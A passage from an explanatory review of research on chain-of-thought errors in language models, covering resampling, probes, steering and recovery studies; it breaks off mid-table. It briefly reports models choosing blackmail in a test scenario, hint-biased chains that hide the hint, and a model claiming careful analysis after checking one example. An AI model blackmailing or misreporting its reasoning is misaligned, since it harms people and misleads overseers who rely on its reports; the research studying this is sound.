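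Off-policy edits usually had small, inconsistent effects on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. On-policy edits had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored 25% to 28% of off-policy edits and 11% of on-policy ones. The content of the sentences may explain part of this difference. A typical on-policy sentence, "However, that's speculative", was specific to a particular plan, whereas the off-policy sentence "But I'm not sure" could go almost anywhere.

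These results suggest that planted errors may look more inert than natural ones, but the evidence from mathematics is mixed. On MATH problems, 9% of the handwritten edits and 32% of the on-policy edits had no local effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on their context.

Another of their experiments shows how a chain can go wrong without a single decisive error. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B exam questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong option. For each of 40 questions, they picked a chain that ended in that option without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and sampled 100 rollouts from each of a series of progressively longer openings of the chain. The longer the opening, the more often the model chose the wrong option, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small choices,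 including whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", for example, appeared 30% less often in chains written with a hint. Correcting any one step of such a chain might therefore do little to change the answer.

### How rare consequential steps are

Du and colleagues applied resampling to many more chains. They used three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, to generate ten responses to each of 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks, with thinking mode off. They also ran the smallest model with thinking mode on for three of the benchmarks, excluding responses longer than 600 steps. They defined a step as a block of text between blank lines and sampled 50 rollouts from each step.

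A step counts as consequential if it changes the probability of the outcome by more than 0.1 in either direction. With 50 rollouts at each point, comparing two neighboring points reliably detects only differences of about 0.28 or more when the starting probability is one half. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at each point.

Du and colleagues therefore assumed that the value stays level for a while and then jumps. This let them pool the rollouts from each level stretch, so a stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts. They counted a step as consequential only if there was at least a 95% probability that its jump exceeded 0.1 and the data placed the jump at exactly that step. To check the method, they selected steps using half of the rollouts and tested them on the other half. Between 97% and 99% of the selected steps passed, compared with 10% to 36% when they tested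 each step separately.

The method discards about a quarter of the jumps that meet its size threshold, because it cannot tie them to one step. It also doesn't count errors whose effect the next step reverses, although such reversals were rare. If the value changes gradually, the method may wrongly assign the whole change to one step.

Measured by self-advantage, 1.8% of the smallest model's steps without thinking mode were consequential on five of the benchmarks and 2.3% on the sixth. With thinking mode, the share was about 0.5%. When success meant the right answer instead, the shares were about 0.5% without thinking mode and 0.2% with it.

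Du and colleagues note that a step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage, if the model was certain to write it or something equivalent. A low share therefore does not mean that the models could have skipped the other steps. Almost every response to the AIME competition problems contained at least one consequential step, while fewer responses to easier benchmarks did.

The prompt can also make a step lose its effect. The smallest model, in thinking mode, judged whether the narrator of each of 100 personal anecdotes was in the wrong. A consequential step appeared in 58% of its responses. When the prompt added that an expert thought the narrator was not in the wrong, the figure fell to 15%, because the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began.

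In correct responses without thinking mode, steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work were most often consequential. With thinking mode, calculations were also among the most consequential steps, although Bogdan and colleagues had found them relatively unimportant. Arithmetic may be less certain in a 1.7-billion-parameter model than in a 14-billion-parameter one, so more depends on each calculation.

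Wrong answers also developed differently in the two modes. Without thinking mode, a single step accounted for at least half of the rise toward the wrong answer in 48% to 56% of incorrect responses. With thinking mode, this happened in only 24% of incorrect responses, while 59% moved toward the wrong answer gradually. Searching for one load-bearing error may therefore often fail in longer chains.

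Thinking mode also raised the share of responses in which a right answer was more likely than not at every step, from 24% to 61%. No error in those chains made failure more likely than success. Du and colleagues conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to respond. But each rollout includes all the remaining reasoning, so a high value at the first step shows only that the model reliably reaches the answer, and it may still need that reasoning to do so.

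### Finding consequential steps by reading

Resampling takes a lot of compute. An average chain in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so 100 rollouts per sentence comes to 14,400 per chain. If each rollout is about half as long as the chain, analyzing one chain requires generating about 30 million tokens.

Some approaches need less computation, such as probes that predict a step's importance from the model's internal activity. Developers who use rollouts to label steps for training a grader may sample as few as eight per step. In a study of how Qwen3-8B screens résumés, Macar and colleagues sampled only one rollout from each sentence, across 500 chains per prompt, and averaged over sentences with similar meanings. This measures the typical effect of a kind of sentence, so it cannot show whether a particular error was load-bearing.

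Reading the chain would take even less compute, but Bogdan and Macar warn in a summary of *Thought Anchors* that it often fails to identify the most important sentences. Du and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem. At step 220, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This did not change its chance of reaching the correct answer it finally gave. At step 305, it wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." That raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, because the model had given one of that point's coordinates the wrong sign.

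In a wider test of judging steps by reading them, Du and colleagues gave four language models the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, and asked them to estimate the step's advantage. They scored these judges by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the steps and about 0.02 for a random one. Because the rollout estimates are noisy, even a perfect judge could score only about 0.6. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065 on the five main benchmarks and 0.080 on the sixth.

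They also fine-tuned the same four models as critics, using rollout results from four-fifths of the data. The table shows the critics' results on the remaining fifth, along with the approximate best results possible given the noise.

| | Incorrect responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Score for ranking all steps** | 0.28–0.30 (ceiling 0.6) | 0.065–0.10 (ceiling 0.5–0.6) |
| **Share of the top 0.5% of steps that were consequential** | 55–60% (ceiling 61%) | 8–16% (ceiling 72%) |

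In incorrect responses, the critics' top picks were about as good as the noise allowed. Some of these picks may have been easy, since many consequential steps in those responses only stated the final answer. Du and colleagues also suggest that an obvious mistake is easier to recognize than the step that made a solution work.

The table uses self-advantage, so on incorrect responses critics get credit for finding steps that led to that particular wrong answer. They did much worse at finding steps that changed the chance of a right answer. On that measure, their ranking scores were between 0.03 and 0.09 over all responses, and only 7% to 21% of their top picks were consequential. Relative to chance, they also no longer did better on incorrect responses than on correct ones. A critic that can find the steps that led a chain to 52 may therefore still be poor at finding the steps that made 51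 less likely.

### The wrong step and its corrected twin

Advantage compares a step with whatever the model would otherwise have written, which may contain the same mistake. An error that the model nearly always makes therefore has an advantage close to zero, even if it does a lot of harm. Suppose the model in the pencil example writes 98 in 90% of rollouts instead of 10%. The value before the step is then 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.50, and the advantage of the 98 is only −0.05, although correcting it would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.45 to 0.95.

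Advantage also measures the effect of a whole step, and the mistake may be only part of that step. The step "Multiply the boxes by the pencils in each: 12 × 8 = 98" contains a good plan and a wrong product. If the model would otherwise often have added 12 and 8, the benefit of the plan could cancel the harm of the wrong product, leaving the step with an advantage near zero.

Comparing the wrong step e with its corrected twin c, as in the definition of a load-bearing error, avoids both problems:

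Q(h, e) − Q(h, c) = A(h, e) − A(h, c)

The value before the step cancels out, so the result doesn't depend on how often the model would have made the mistake. In both versions of the pencil example, the result is 0.45 − 0.95 = −0.50. Liao and colleagues made a similar comparison with planted errors, using opening steps that differed only in the stated result.

*InT* does nearly the same for natural errors. It used 334 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. The model compared each of its failed chains with a reference solution, located the first error and wrote one replacement step. It then continued from three different points.

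| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Just before the error** | 31 | 0.073% |
| **After the error** | 29 | 0.071% |
| **After the replacement step** | 80 | 1.56% |

Plain resampling compares only the first two rows, which would suggest that the errors hardly mattered. But the replacement steps show that the model could do much better from the same point. The two lowest rates do not fit the stated 32 rollouts per problem, since solving 29 problems even once each would give a rate of at least 0.27%. But the numbers of solved problems show the same pattern.

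The replacement steps may have done more than remove a mistake, because the model had seen a reference solution when it wrote them. The model solved 47 problems when it wrote the replacements without the reference solution, and 101 when a larger model wrote them with it. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from new information in the replacements. A stricter replacement would change only what is false and add no hint about what to do next.

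*Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) uses a related comparison for agents, which act in an environment over many steps. A teacher model continues several times each from an error and from a state in which the error has been undone, with the same remaining budget of steps and tokens. Without equal budgets, an early restart could succeed more often just because it had more steps and tokens left. The paper calls an error recoverable if at least half of the continuations from it succeed. By that rule, an error that cuts the success rate from 100% to 50% is recoverable, although it is clearly load-bearing.

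## Measuring and changing the model's internal use of steps

When Claude 3 Opus recovered from Yee and colleagues' planted errors without visibly correcting them, the text could not show whether the model had detected the errors or ignored them. Evidence from inside the model might show which happened.

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict something from these activations, such as the value of a variable or whether a step is correct. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can change the activations while the model runs and see whether the answer changes. One way to do this is steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers, known as a direction, to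 the activations.

Suppose a chain contains the error 12 × 8 = 98 but gives 51 as its final answer. If a probe finds 96 in the activations soon after the error, the model may have silently corrected it. If steering makes the model answer 52 instead, the model had probably not been using the 98.

### When the answer takes shape

If a model settles on its answer while reading the question, the answer depends little on the chain, so errors there would mostly be inert. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with artificial problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. The models solved them one equation at a time, writing B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every token and layer, and tested the probes on problems they had not been trained on.

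Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain, the best probe identified the final answer in 17.9% of problems and the intermediate value B in 50.5%. During the chain, these figures rose to 97.4% and 100%, and probes could read the values a few tokens before the model wrote them. Eight other models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

Kudo and colleagues also copied activations from a run on one problem into a run on another. Replacing activations in the chain could change the final answer, but replacing those in the question could not. The later part of the chain had the most influence. Errors in such chains should therefore often be load-bearing. But the prompt contained worked examples with every step written out, so the result may not hold for easy questions in ordinary use.

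Some problems included an equation irrelevant to the answer, such as C = 4 + 5. No probe identified the value of C more than 44% of the time, so the model may never have fully computed that value.

Kudo and colleagues also looked at problems that Llama-3.2-3B got wrong. The probe had often found the right value at an earlier token, before the model wrote a wrong one. They do not know why the model lost the right value. A value that persists in the activations could in principle also help a model recover from a written error, but these examples show only right values being lost.

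Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, make a stronger claim about information that models hold but do not use. They altered one step in a chain, deleted everything after it, and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. If M is the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one, their measure is

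100 × (M_original − M_altered) / |M_original|

A result of 100 means the preference disappeared, and a negative result means it grew. On grade-school mathematics, the measure averaged 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On logic puzzles about invented creatures, it was −52.5 for Gemma, which still got 99% of the puzzles right. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had worked out the answer in advance and that the chain was a distraction. The alteration itself might also have favored the right answer, because in their example it changes "every" to "no", which could make a model more likely to answer "false".

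The paper's main evidence that a model's activations can contain information it doesn't use comes from a task in which the model reads a string of brackets and has to give the next closing bracket. A probe read the nesting depth from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, yet Gemma got none of the answers right. But each step of the chain included the depth, and the probe read the activations at the end of the step, so it may have picked up the written number. The depth is also not enough to solve the task, because the model has to track which type of bracket is open.

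Ye and colleagues also describe a "reasoning horizon", the step where an alteration has the greatest effect. They place it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and suggest that models make little use of later steps. But their table gives positions between 63% and 100%, and in the logic puzzles the last step was the most influential for two of the three models. The study used 100 examples per task, and two of its three tasks were synthetic.

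### Predicting which steps matter

A probe that could predict which sentences are important would avoid the computation needed for resampling. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* trained such probes for five reasoning models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, using correct chains for difficult mathematics problems.

Because the chains were redundant, altering one sentence rarely changed the answer, whether the researchers deleted it, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or swapped its activations for an average taken from unrelated contexts. They therefore looked for a small set of sentences that were enough when taken together:

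1. They kept only problems that the model could not reliably solve without a chain.
2. They deleted sentences that gave away the answer, then cut the chain at the first point where the model could already answer correctly.
3. They removed more sentences for as long as the model still got at least four of five sampled answers right and still found the shortened text fairly probable.

On average, 17% to 30% of the sentences before the cut remained, and these counted as important. Removing the sentences with the least measured influence inside the model first generally left the shortest chains. An order that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose by reading the text left longer chains than a random order, although the random procedure also tried more removals.

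The probes distinguished important from removable sentences with 80% to 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini reached at most 60%, even when given the whole chain. When the probes used activations from a sentence processed without the preceding text, their accuracy fell by 8 to 25 percentage points. A sentence's activations depend only on that sentence and the text before it, so the probes could identify its importance before the model had written any step that used it.

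Since the labels came from a ranking based on the model's internals, the probes might just have learned to reproduce that ranking. To check this, the researchers trained new probes on labels from the random removal order, and these were still 75% to 83% accurate. With random labels, accuracy was 50%. Simple features such as a sentence's length, position and number of digits predicted importance less well than the activations did.

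The reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers left out sentences of intermediate importance, which would have been the hardest to classify, and reported each probe's best result on the evaluation data over the course of training. Probes worked about as well when a different model read the chain. Any capable model may therefore be able to recognize importance from the text, so the probe's success does not show how the original model used the sentence.

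*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) reports that small probes can also predict the importance scores that come from resampling, using a tiny fraction of the compute. These scores come closer to testing whether an error is load-bearing, since resampling lets the model recover. But the probes in both papers predict the importance of steps, not of the mistakes in them.

### Errors in the computational graph

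Another approach is to look for signs of the error itself. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Boolean logic, arithmetic and grade-school word problems. They replaced parts of the network with approximations called transcoders, which represent each computation as a small number of active features. Some features have a recognizable meaning, such as multiplication. They built a graph for each step showing how the input tokens and features influenced the model's output, then trained a classifier to recognize wrong steps from the graphs' statistics.

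The table shows the chance that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Ordinary probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 75.9% | 58.8% | 53–54% |
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 54% |
| Word problems | 70.2% | 62.6% | 56% |

Even so, the classifier could catch 95% of the wrong steps only by also flagging 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in word problems.

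The most useful statistics described how strongly the features were active and how much they influenced the output. Removing them raised the false alarm rate in arithmetic from 37% to 49%, while removing the statistics on the graph's shape raised it only to 39%. In the word problems, correct and wrong steps also differed in how densely connected their graphs were and how many features were active. The signature of error was not general, and a classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.0% on word problems, less than the best other method.

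In the synthetic tasks, the classifier learned mainly from errors that would change the answer if left uncorrected. After each step, the model wrote out what remained of the expression, and a program checked whether its value was still right. The researchers kept a step only if the program and a judge model agreed on its label, so a false step that left the value unchanged would usually be excluded. They also discarded everything after the first wrong step, so the training data contained no examples of the model repairing an error.

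In two cases, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues corrected an error by changing a single feature. In one, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98, and ended with 105. The graph showed that a feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then the right answer, 147.

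In the other case, the model had to find the negative of 5 + (4 × 9). It reached 41, then subtracted 41 from −1 to get −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model instead calculated −1 × 41 = −41. Both errors were load-bearing, and the repairs are evidence that these features contributed to them. But two cases are too few to tell how often such a repair would work, and almost any disturbance to a model might sometimes correct a mistake.

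### Making a model follow or ignore an error

Zhao, Sun and colleagues, who devised the True-Thinking Score, tried to control whether a model used a step. They averaged the activations of sentences with very high scores and subtracted the average for sentences with a score of zero. They then added the resulting True-Thinking direction to the activations of other sentences, or subtracted it from them.

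The researchers extracted the True-Thinking direction from one set of problems and tested it on another. In the first test, the model had answered correctly despite a sentence with altered numbers, and they added the direction to that sentence. In the second, the altered sentence had led to a wrong answer, and they subtracted the direction. The table shows how often the answer changed as intended on MATH, with results for a random direction of the same size in brackets.

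| Model | Right answer became wrong | Wrong answer became right |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.8% (2.0%) | 69.2% (30.2%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% (5.0%) | 54.2% (47.9%) |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 59.5% (21.5%) | 56.3% (44.6%) |

The first test suggests that steering can turn an inert error into a load-bearing one, at least in the Qwen model. The second test is less convincing because steering in random directions also corrected many answers. All the figures come from the layer with the best result, so they overstate what steering at a layer chosen in advance would achieve.

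The first test counted any wrong answer as a success, so even it does not quite prove that the model followed the error. If the altered step is 12 × 8 = 98, an answer of 52 would suggest that the model used the 98, while an answer of 37 would suggest that steering had confused it. The random directions help rule out general confusion, but checking for the specific answer that the error implies would be better.

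Adding the steering direction also increased the model's attention to the steered tokens by an average of 193%, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32%. But attention alone does not seem to explain the effect of steering, because directly multiplying the attention to the altered sentence by 100 made only 10.0% of the Qwen model's right answers on MATH wrong.

The same direction could help a model use a correction. Zhao, Sun and colleagues collected cases in which the model ignored a correct check in the chain and followed earlier errors to a wrong answer. Adding the direction to the check led to the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases. A correction in the text may therefore not make an earlier error inert, because the model also has to use it. The researchers steered only models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

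### Steering toward correct states

The True-Thinking direction changes whether a model uses a step, but someone still has to know which steps the model should use. A single direction that pushed the model toward correct reasoning would be more convenient, but Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for one in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* and did not find it.

A model with only 3 million parameters was trained to play ChainSearch, an arithmetic game in which it combines some of six numbers to reach a target and can abandon a line of calculation and go back. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the move 6 × 75 = 450 is a mistake because no sequence of further moves leads from there to 425. The move 10 × 50 = 500 keeps the target within reach, since 500 − 75 = 425. Each state can therefore be labeled exactly by whether the model can still reach the target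 by going forward or has to backtrack.

Probes could predict both this label and whether the final answer would be right. Their predictions about the final answer were better than chance early in the chain, and by the end they ranked a successful chain above an unsuccessful one about 94% of the time.

Nwadike and colleagues then tried steering the model with the probe directions, with the average difference between correct and incorrect states, and with a direction optimized to make the right final answer more likely. They varied the layer, the strength and the point in the chain, but nothing consistently helped. In the main tests on attention heads, the best result for final answers was 5 problems corrected and 3 made wrong, out of 256. Steering all 22 attention heads with the probe directions corrected 3 and made 7 wrong. When they steered more often, more answers changed, mainly for the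 worse.

The model's activations thus contained information about whether it had made a mistake, but adding more of the same signal did not correct its reasoning. One possible reason is that information about whether a state is a dead end doesn't identify a better move. Larger models, or models that have learned to reason about more than one game, might respond differently.

### Whether intervening changes the mechanism

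In all these experiments, the intervention may change the mechanism it is supposed to reveal. A model that reads an unnatural text, or has activations it would never produce on its own, may reach its answer differently than usual. Blocking attention to a sentence, as Bogdan and colleagues did, has this problem too. The graph study has a similar problem even before any intervention, because its graphs describe a modified copy of Llama whose transcoders only approximate the original network.

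One response is to keep the text as natural as possible. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* removed sentences rather than replacing them, because replacements can introduce other differences, and required the remaining text to be reasonably probable under the model. Ye and colleagues rejected altered steps that changed the length by more than two tokens or made the text much less probable. These filters exclude the strangest texts, but a chain with most of its sentences missing is still unlike anything the model normally writes.

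Researchers can also check whether different interventions give similar results. In the probe study, deleting a sentence, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it and averaging its activations had highly correlated effects. The correlation for final answers is little evidence of agreement, since most of those effects were close to zero. The effects on the activations of later sentences were also correlated, which is better evidence that the results did not depend on one artificial edit. But all four interventions could still distort the results in the same way.

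*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* argues that if probes can predict importance scores from activations recorded without any intervention, the scores probably reflect something real in the model's computation. Successful prediction does show that the scores aren't pure noise, but they could still be systematically biased. For example, if resampling always produced inflated scores for sentences that begin with "Wait", a probe could learn to predict those scores from the activations for that word. A stronger test would be to train a probe on the results of one kind of intervention and check whether it can predict the effects of a very different one.

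## Errors that models make unprompted

A model's own error is text that the model was likely to produce at that point in the chain, so it fits the surrounding steps, and the model may accept it when it rereads the chain. The error may also share a cause with later errors. For example, a model that misreads the pencil problem as having 14 boxes may write 14 × 8 = 112 and then misread the question again when it checks the result. Correcting the 112 would leave the misreading in place. An error planted by an experimenter usually doesn't fit the surrounding steps as well or share a cause with later errors.

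*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learning to fix planted errors helps models correct natural ones. The researchers trained three small models on multiplication and Sudoku. A fifth of the example chains contained planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The researchers then cut new chains just after an error and had the models continue. The natural errors came from sister models trained only on correct chains.

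Qwen2.5 flagged a mistake after 94% of the planted Sudoku errors but only 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication it flagged 78% of the natural errors and corrected 40%, sometimes repeating the original mistake as its correction. The models seem to have been worse at catching and fixing errors in the places where they were prone to make them. Unfamiliar kinds of error cannot explain the gap in multiplication, because the program that planted errors could reproduce at least 95% of the natural ones exactly. But these were small models trained on a fixed routine, so the gap may be smaller in models that learned to correct themselves through reinforcement learning.

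### Wrong steps in translation

Bao and Carpuat looked for natural errors in translation. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, translated 100 English sentences into each of seven languages. GPT-5.2 judged each chain five times, treating each sentence as a step. It looked for claims that the English did not support, contradictions within the chain, and decisions that the translation did not follow. An error counted if it appeared in at least three of the five judgments. The researchers dropped errors that the chain later corrected, so the results don't cover open repairs.

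The judge found errors in 72.8% of Qwen3-8B's chains, averaging 3.0 per chain, and in 80.1% of Ministral-3-8B's, averaging 3.6. To test whether the judge was counting trivial faults as errors, three bilingual specialists per language checked 30 of Qwen3-8B's translations into Urdu and 30 into Spanish.

| | Urdu | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors the judge flagged** | 189 | 58 |
| **Share that the specialists confirmed** | 93.1% | 50.0% |
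| **Share of confirmed errors reflected in the translation** | 41.1% | 84.0% |
| **Translations with no major error of meaning** | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The judge was much less reliable in Spanish, where the specialists rejected 38% of its flags outright. Some of its objections concerned ambiguities in the English, such as whether "garage" meant a repair shop.

"Reflected" means only that the specialists could see the step's claim or decision in the translation. In one Spanish chain, the model chose *plumilla*, a pen nib, for a chick's "down", and the word appeared in the translation, changing its meaning. About 24 of the confirmed Spanish errors were reflected, but only five of the 30 translations clearly had a major error. Many of the reflected errors therefore probably did little harm, unless nearly all of them fell in those five translations.

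An error in the reasoning can also harm a translation without appearing in it. More than half of the confirmed Urdu errors were not reflected in the translations, but none of the Urdu translations was acceptable. Bao and Carpuat suggest that some of these errors may have caused different mistakes in the output. Even when an error is reflected, the reasoning may not have caused it, since the model might have written *plumilla* without any reasoning. Testing whether the reasoning caused the mistake requires changing the chain.

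### Hedging, deleting and rewriting

Bao and Carpuat changed the reasoning chain in six ways. Each time, they put the changed chain in the model's prompt, turned thinking mode off, and asked for a new translation.

- **Hedging** adds a warning that the wrong sentence needs checking.
- **Removal** deletes the wrong sentence but keeps everything after it.
- **Re-reasoning** deletes the wrong sentence and everything after it, explains the problem, and has the model write the rest again.
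- **Oracle-1** keeps the whole chain and adds a note about one error.
- **Oracle-K** adds notes about all the errors.
- **Hindsight** shows the model a reference translation, has it write a new chain leading there, and uses that chain instead.

The table shows the share of flagged errors that each change resolved. "Five languages" combines the results for Spanish, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

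| Change | Qwen3-8B, five languages | Qwen3-8B, Urdu | Ministral-3-8B, five languages | Ministral-3-8B, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 3% | 0.5% | 49% | 20% |
| Removal | 6% | 0.3% | 54% | 41% |
| Re-reasoning | 53% | 0.3% | 63% | 47% |
| Oracle-1 | 29% | 0% | 70% | 32% |
| Oracle-K | 31% | 0% | 68% | 30% |
| Hindsight | 77% | 0.3% | 86% | 35% |

Removing the errors had little effect on Qwen3-8B, but this does not show they were inert, because the later sentences stayed in the chain. Those sentences may have repeated the wrong choice or contained a draft translation for the model to copy.

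Re-reasoning avoids this problem and resolved about half of Qwen3-8B's errors in the five languages. But translation quality, measured by COMET (an automatic score usually between 0 and 1), fell slightly in every language. For Ministral-3-8B it fell by 0.07 to 0.20, so the new reasoning probably introduced other problems. Bao and Carpuat did not rewrite any chains with the error left in, so some errors may have disappeared just because the model wrote something different the second time.

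Hindsight resolved the most errors in the five languages, but it gives the model a translation to aim for, so its results are weak evidence about the original errors. In Urdu it raised Qwen3-8B's COMET score by 0.107, the largest gain in the study, yet resolved only one of 399 errors. The number of resolved errors is therefore a poor measure of translation quality.

Bao and Carpuat conclude that precisely repairing a step does not fix the translation. None of their changes fully tests this, because none replaces the false sentence with a true one and then reruns the rest. The oracle notes come closest, but the paper describes them inconsistently. In the main text, they give wording from the reference translation, while the template in the appendix contains only the judge's account of the error. The notes resolved many errors but never changed the COMET score by more than about 0.013. This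 may be because most of the errors mattered little to overall quality, or because a score for a whole sentence barely changes when one word is wrong.

### Recovery in thinking models

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) measured the recovery rate, the share of chains with at least one natural failure that still end in the right answer. They collected 15,282 chains from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, about half of them reasoning models. GPT-4o read each chain alongside the correct answer and marked failures such as invalid inferences, factual errors and skipped steps.

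| Benchmark | Thinking models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles (visual logic) | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (university subjects with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 11.1% | 24.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 fields) | 16.8% | 6.3% |

Thinking models recovered more than twice as often on three of the benchmarks, but less than half as often on LogiQA2. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that quickly recognizing the form of an argument helps on LogiQA2, so skipping steps often works.

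All these rates are far below the 91% or more that most models achieved after von Recum and colleagues planted errors, at least partly because that experiment used only problems the models could solve.

Many of the recoveries did not involve a repair. One of the failures on GPT-4o's list was a "lucky guess", meaning a right answer with wrong reasoning, which counts as a recovery by definition. Lucky guesses made up 11.8% of the other models' chains on LogiQA2, and the published rates imply that all their recoveries made up only about 13%. For thinking models on MATH-500, the figures were 7.9% and about 12%.

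Among chains with a failure, those in which the model corrected itself were 39 percentage points more likely to reach a correct answer. Part of this gap may come from how the judge identified failures. The judge can count a slip as a failure even if it is the model's only slip and the model openly fixes it, so some chains are in the sample because they contain a successful repair.

To control for difficulty, the researchers had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem. In thinking mode, attempts with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than attempts without it. The difference was 8 points for the version without thinking. An attempt that was already going well might still be more likely both to include a correction and to succeed.

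In the same comparison, expressing doubt made almost no difference for the thinking version. When that version was prompted to express doubt at every step, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 84.8% to 80.2% and its recovery rate fell from 57.1% to 46.2%. Doubt may therefore help only when it leads the model to revise something.

*A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) measured recovery without needing a judge to find errors. It recorded each model's current answer at points within its chains and sampled continuations from those points. The Qwen3 model recovered in 26.6% of continuations that started from a wrong answer, and the DeepSeek model in 18.9%. Continuations that started from a right answer went wrong 1.4% and 1.9% of the time, respectively.

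These recoveries were very unevenly distributed. If each of Qwen3's wrong answers had the same 26.6% chance of recovery, at least one of four continuations would succeed in 71% of cases, but the actual figure was 35.7%. For DeepSeek, it was 26.0% instead of the expected 57%. The models escaped some wrong states easily but remained stuck in many others despite repeated attempts.

### The same step alone and in a chain

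Another way to measure the effect of natural errors is to replace a model's earlier answers with correct ones. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Omanic* with 967 questions, each made up of four smaller questions, treated here as steps. In one example, the steps are to find who wrote *Candida* (Bernard Shaw), his country of citizenship (Ireland), how many committees of three can be formed from seven people (35), and which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael).

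When models answered without written reasoning, they got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time if they had to use their own earlier answers and 28.3% of the time with correct earlier answers. Most of these errors would therefore have occurred anyway, because the fourth step was harder than the others. Without this comparison, the high error rate at the end could look like the accumulated effect of earlier mistakes.

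The 4.7 points are an average over all chains, including those with no earlier error. If, for example, a quarter of the chains contained a wrong earlier answer, the error rate at step four would be about 19 points higher on average in those chains because of it. The multiple-choice format may also have helped models choose correctly despite a wrong earlier answer.

### Silent repairs and invalid shortcuts

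Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that silent repairs, in which a model makes an error and later fixes it without saying so, "appear frequently in multi-step maths problems". The study they cite for this, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), found very few in the correct solutions of five chat models. The rates were at most 0.12% on grade-school problems, 0.4% to 2.1% on competition problems, and 0.2% to 2.1% on other mathematics and physics questions.

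Arcuschin and colleagues report this as a negative result and suspect that the remaining cases occurred because the models had memorized the answers. In one case, GPT-4o wrote y = 2 × y and later used y = 2 × 70 = 140, which could just as well be a slip in notation. In another, DeepSeek V3 calculated a price of −60, wrote that a price cannot be negative, and continued with 60, so the change was not silent.

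These rates are shares of all correct solutions, most of which may have contained no error to repair. They therefore do not show how often models silently repair errors that they make unprompted, and they do not conflict with Yee and colleagues' finding that models often recovered silently from planted errors.

Some models can reach right answers even when the whole chain is invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on arithmetic word problems paired with chains from other problems. The models still solved 82% of problems like those in training, including nearly all those with up to four operations. Accuracy fell to 20% at fifteen operations. On short problems, the models must have calculated the answer without valid written steps.

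Arcuschin and colleagues found many more invalid shortcuts than silent repairs. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem is to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, wrote that it had carefully examined the constraints, and gave the correct answer that only n = 1 works.

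The table shows the share of correct solutions with such a shortcut. For the first column of results, a judge model flagged candidates and a researcher checked them. The second column shows what a newer judge model flagged, apparently without a researcher checking it.

| Model | Checked by hand | Newer judge |
|---|---|---|
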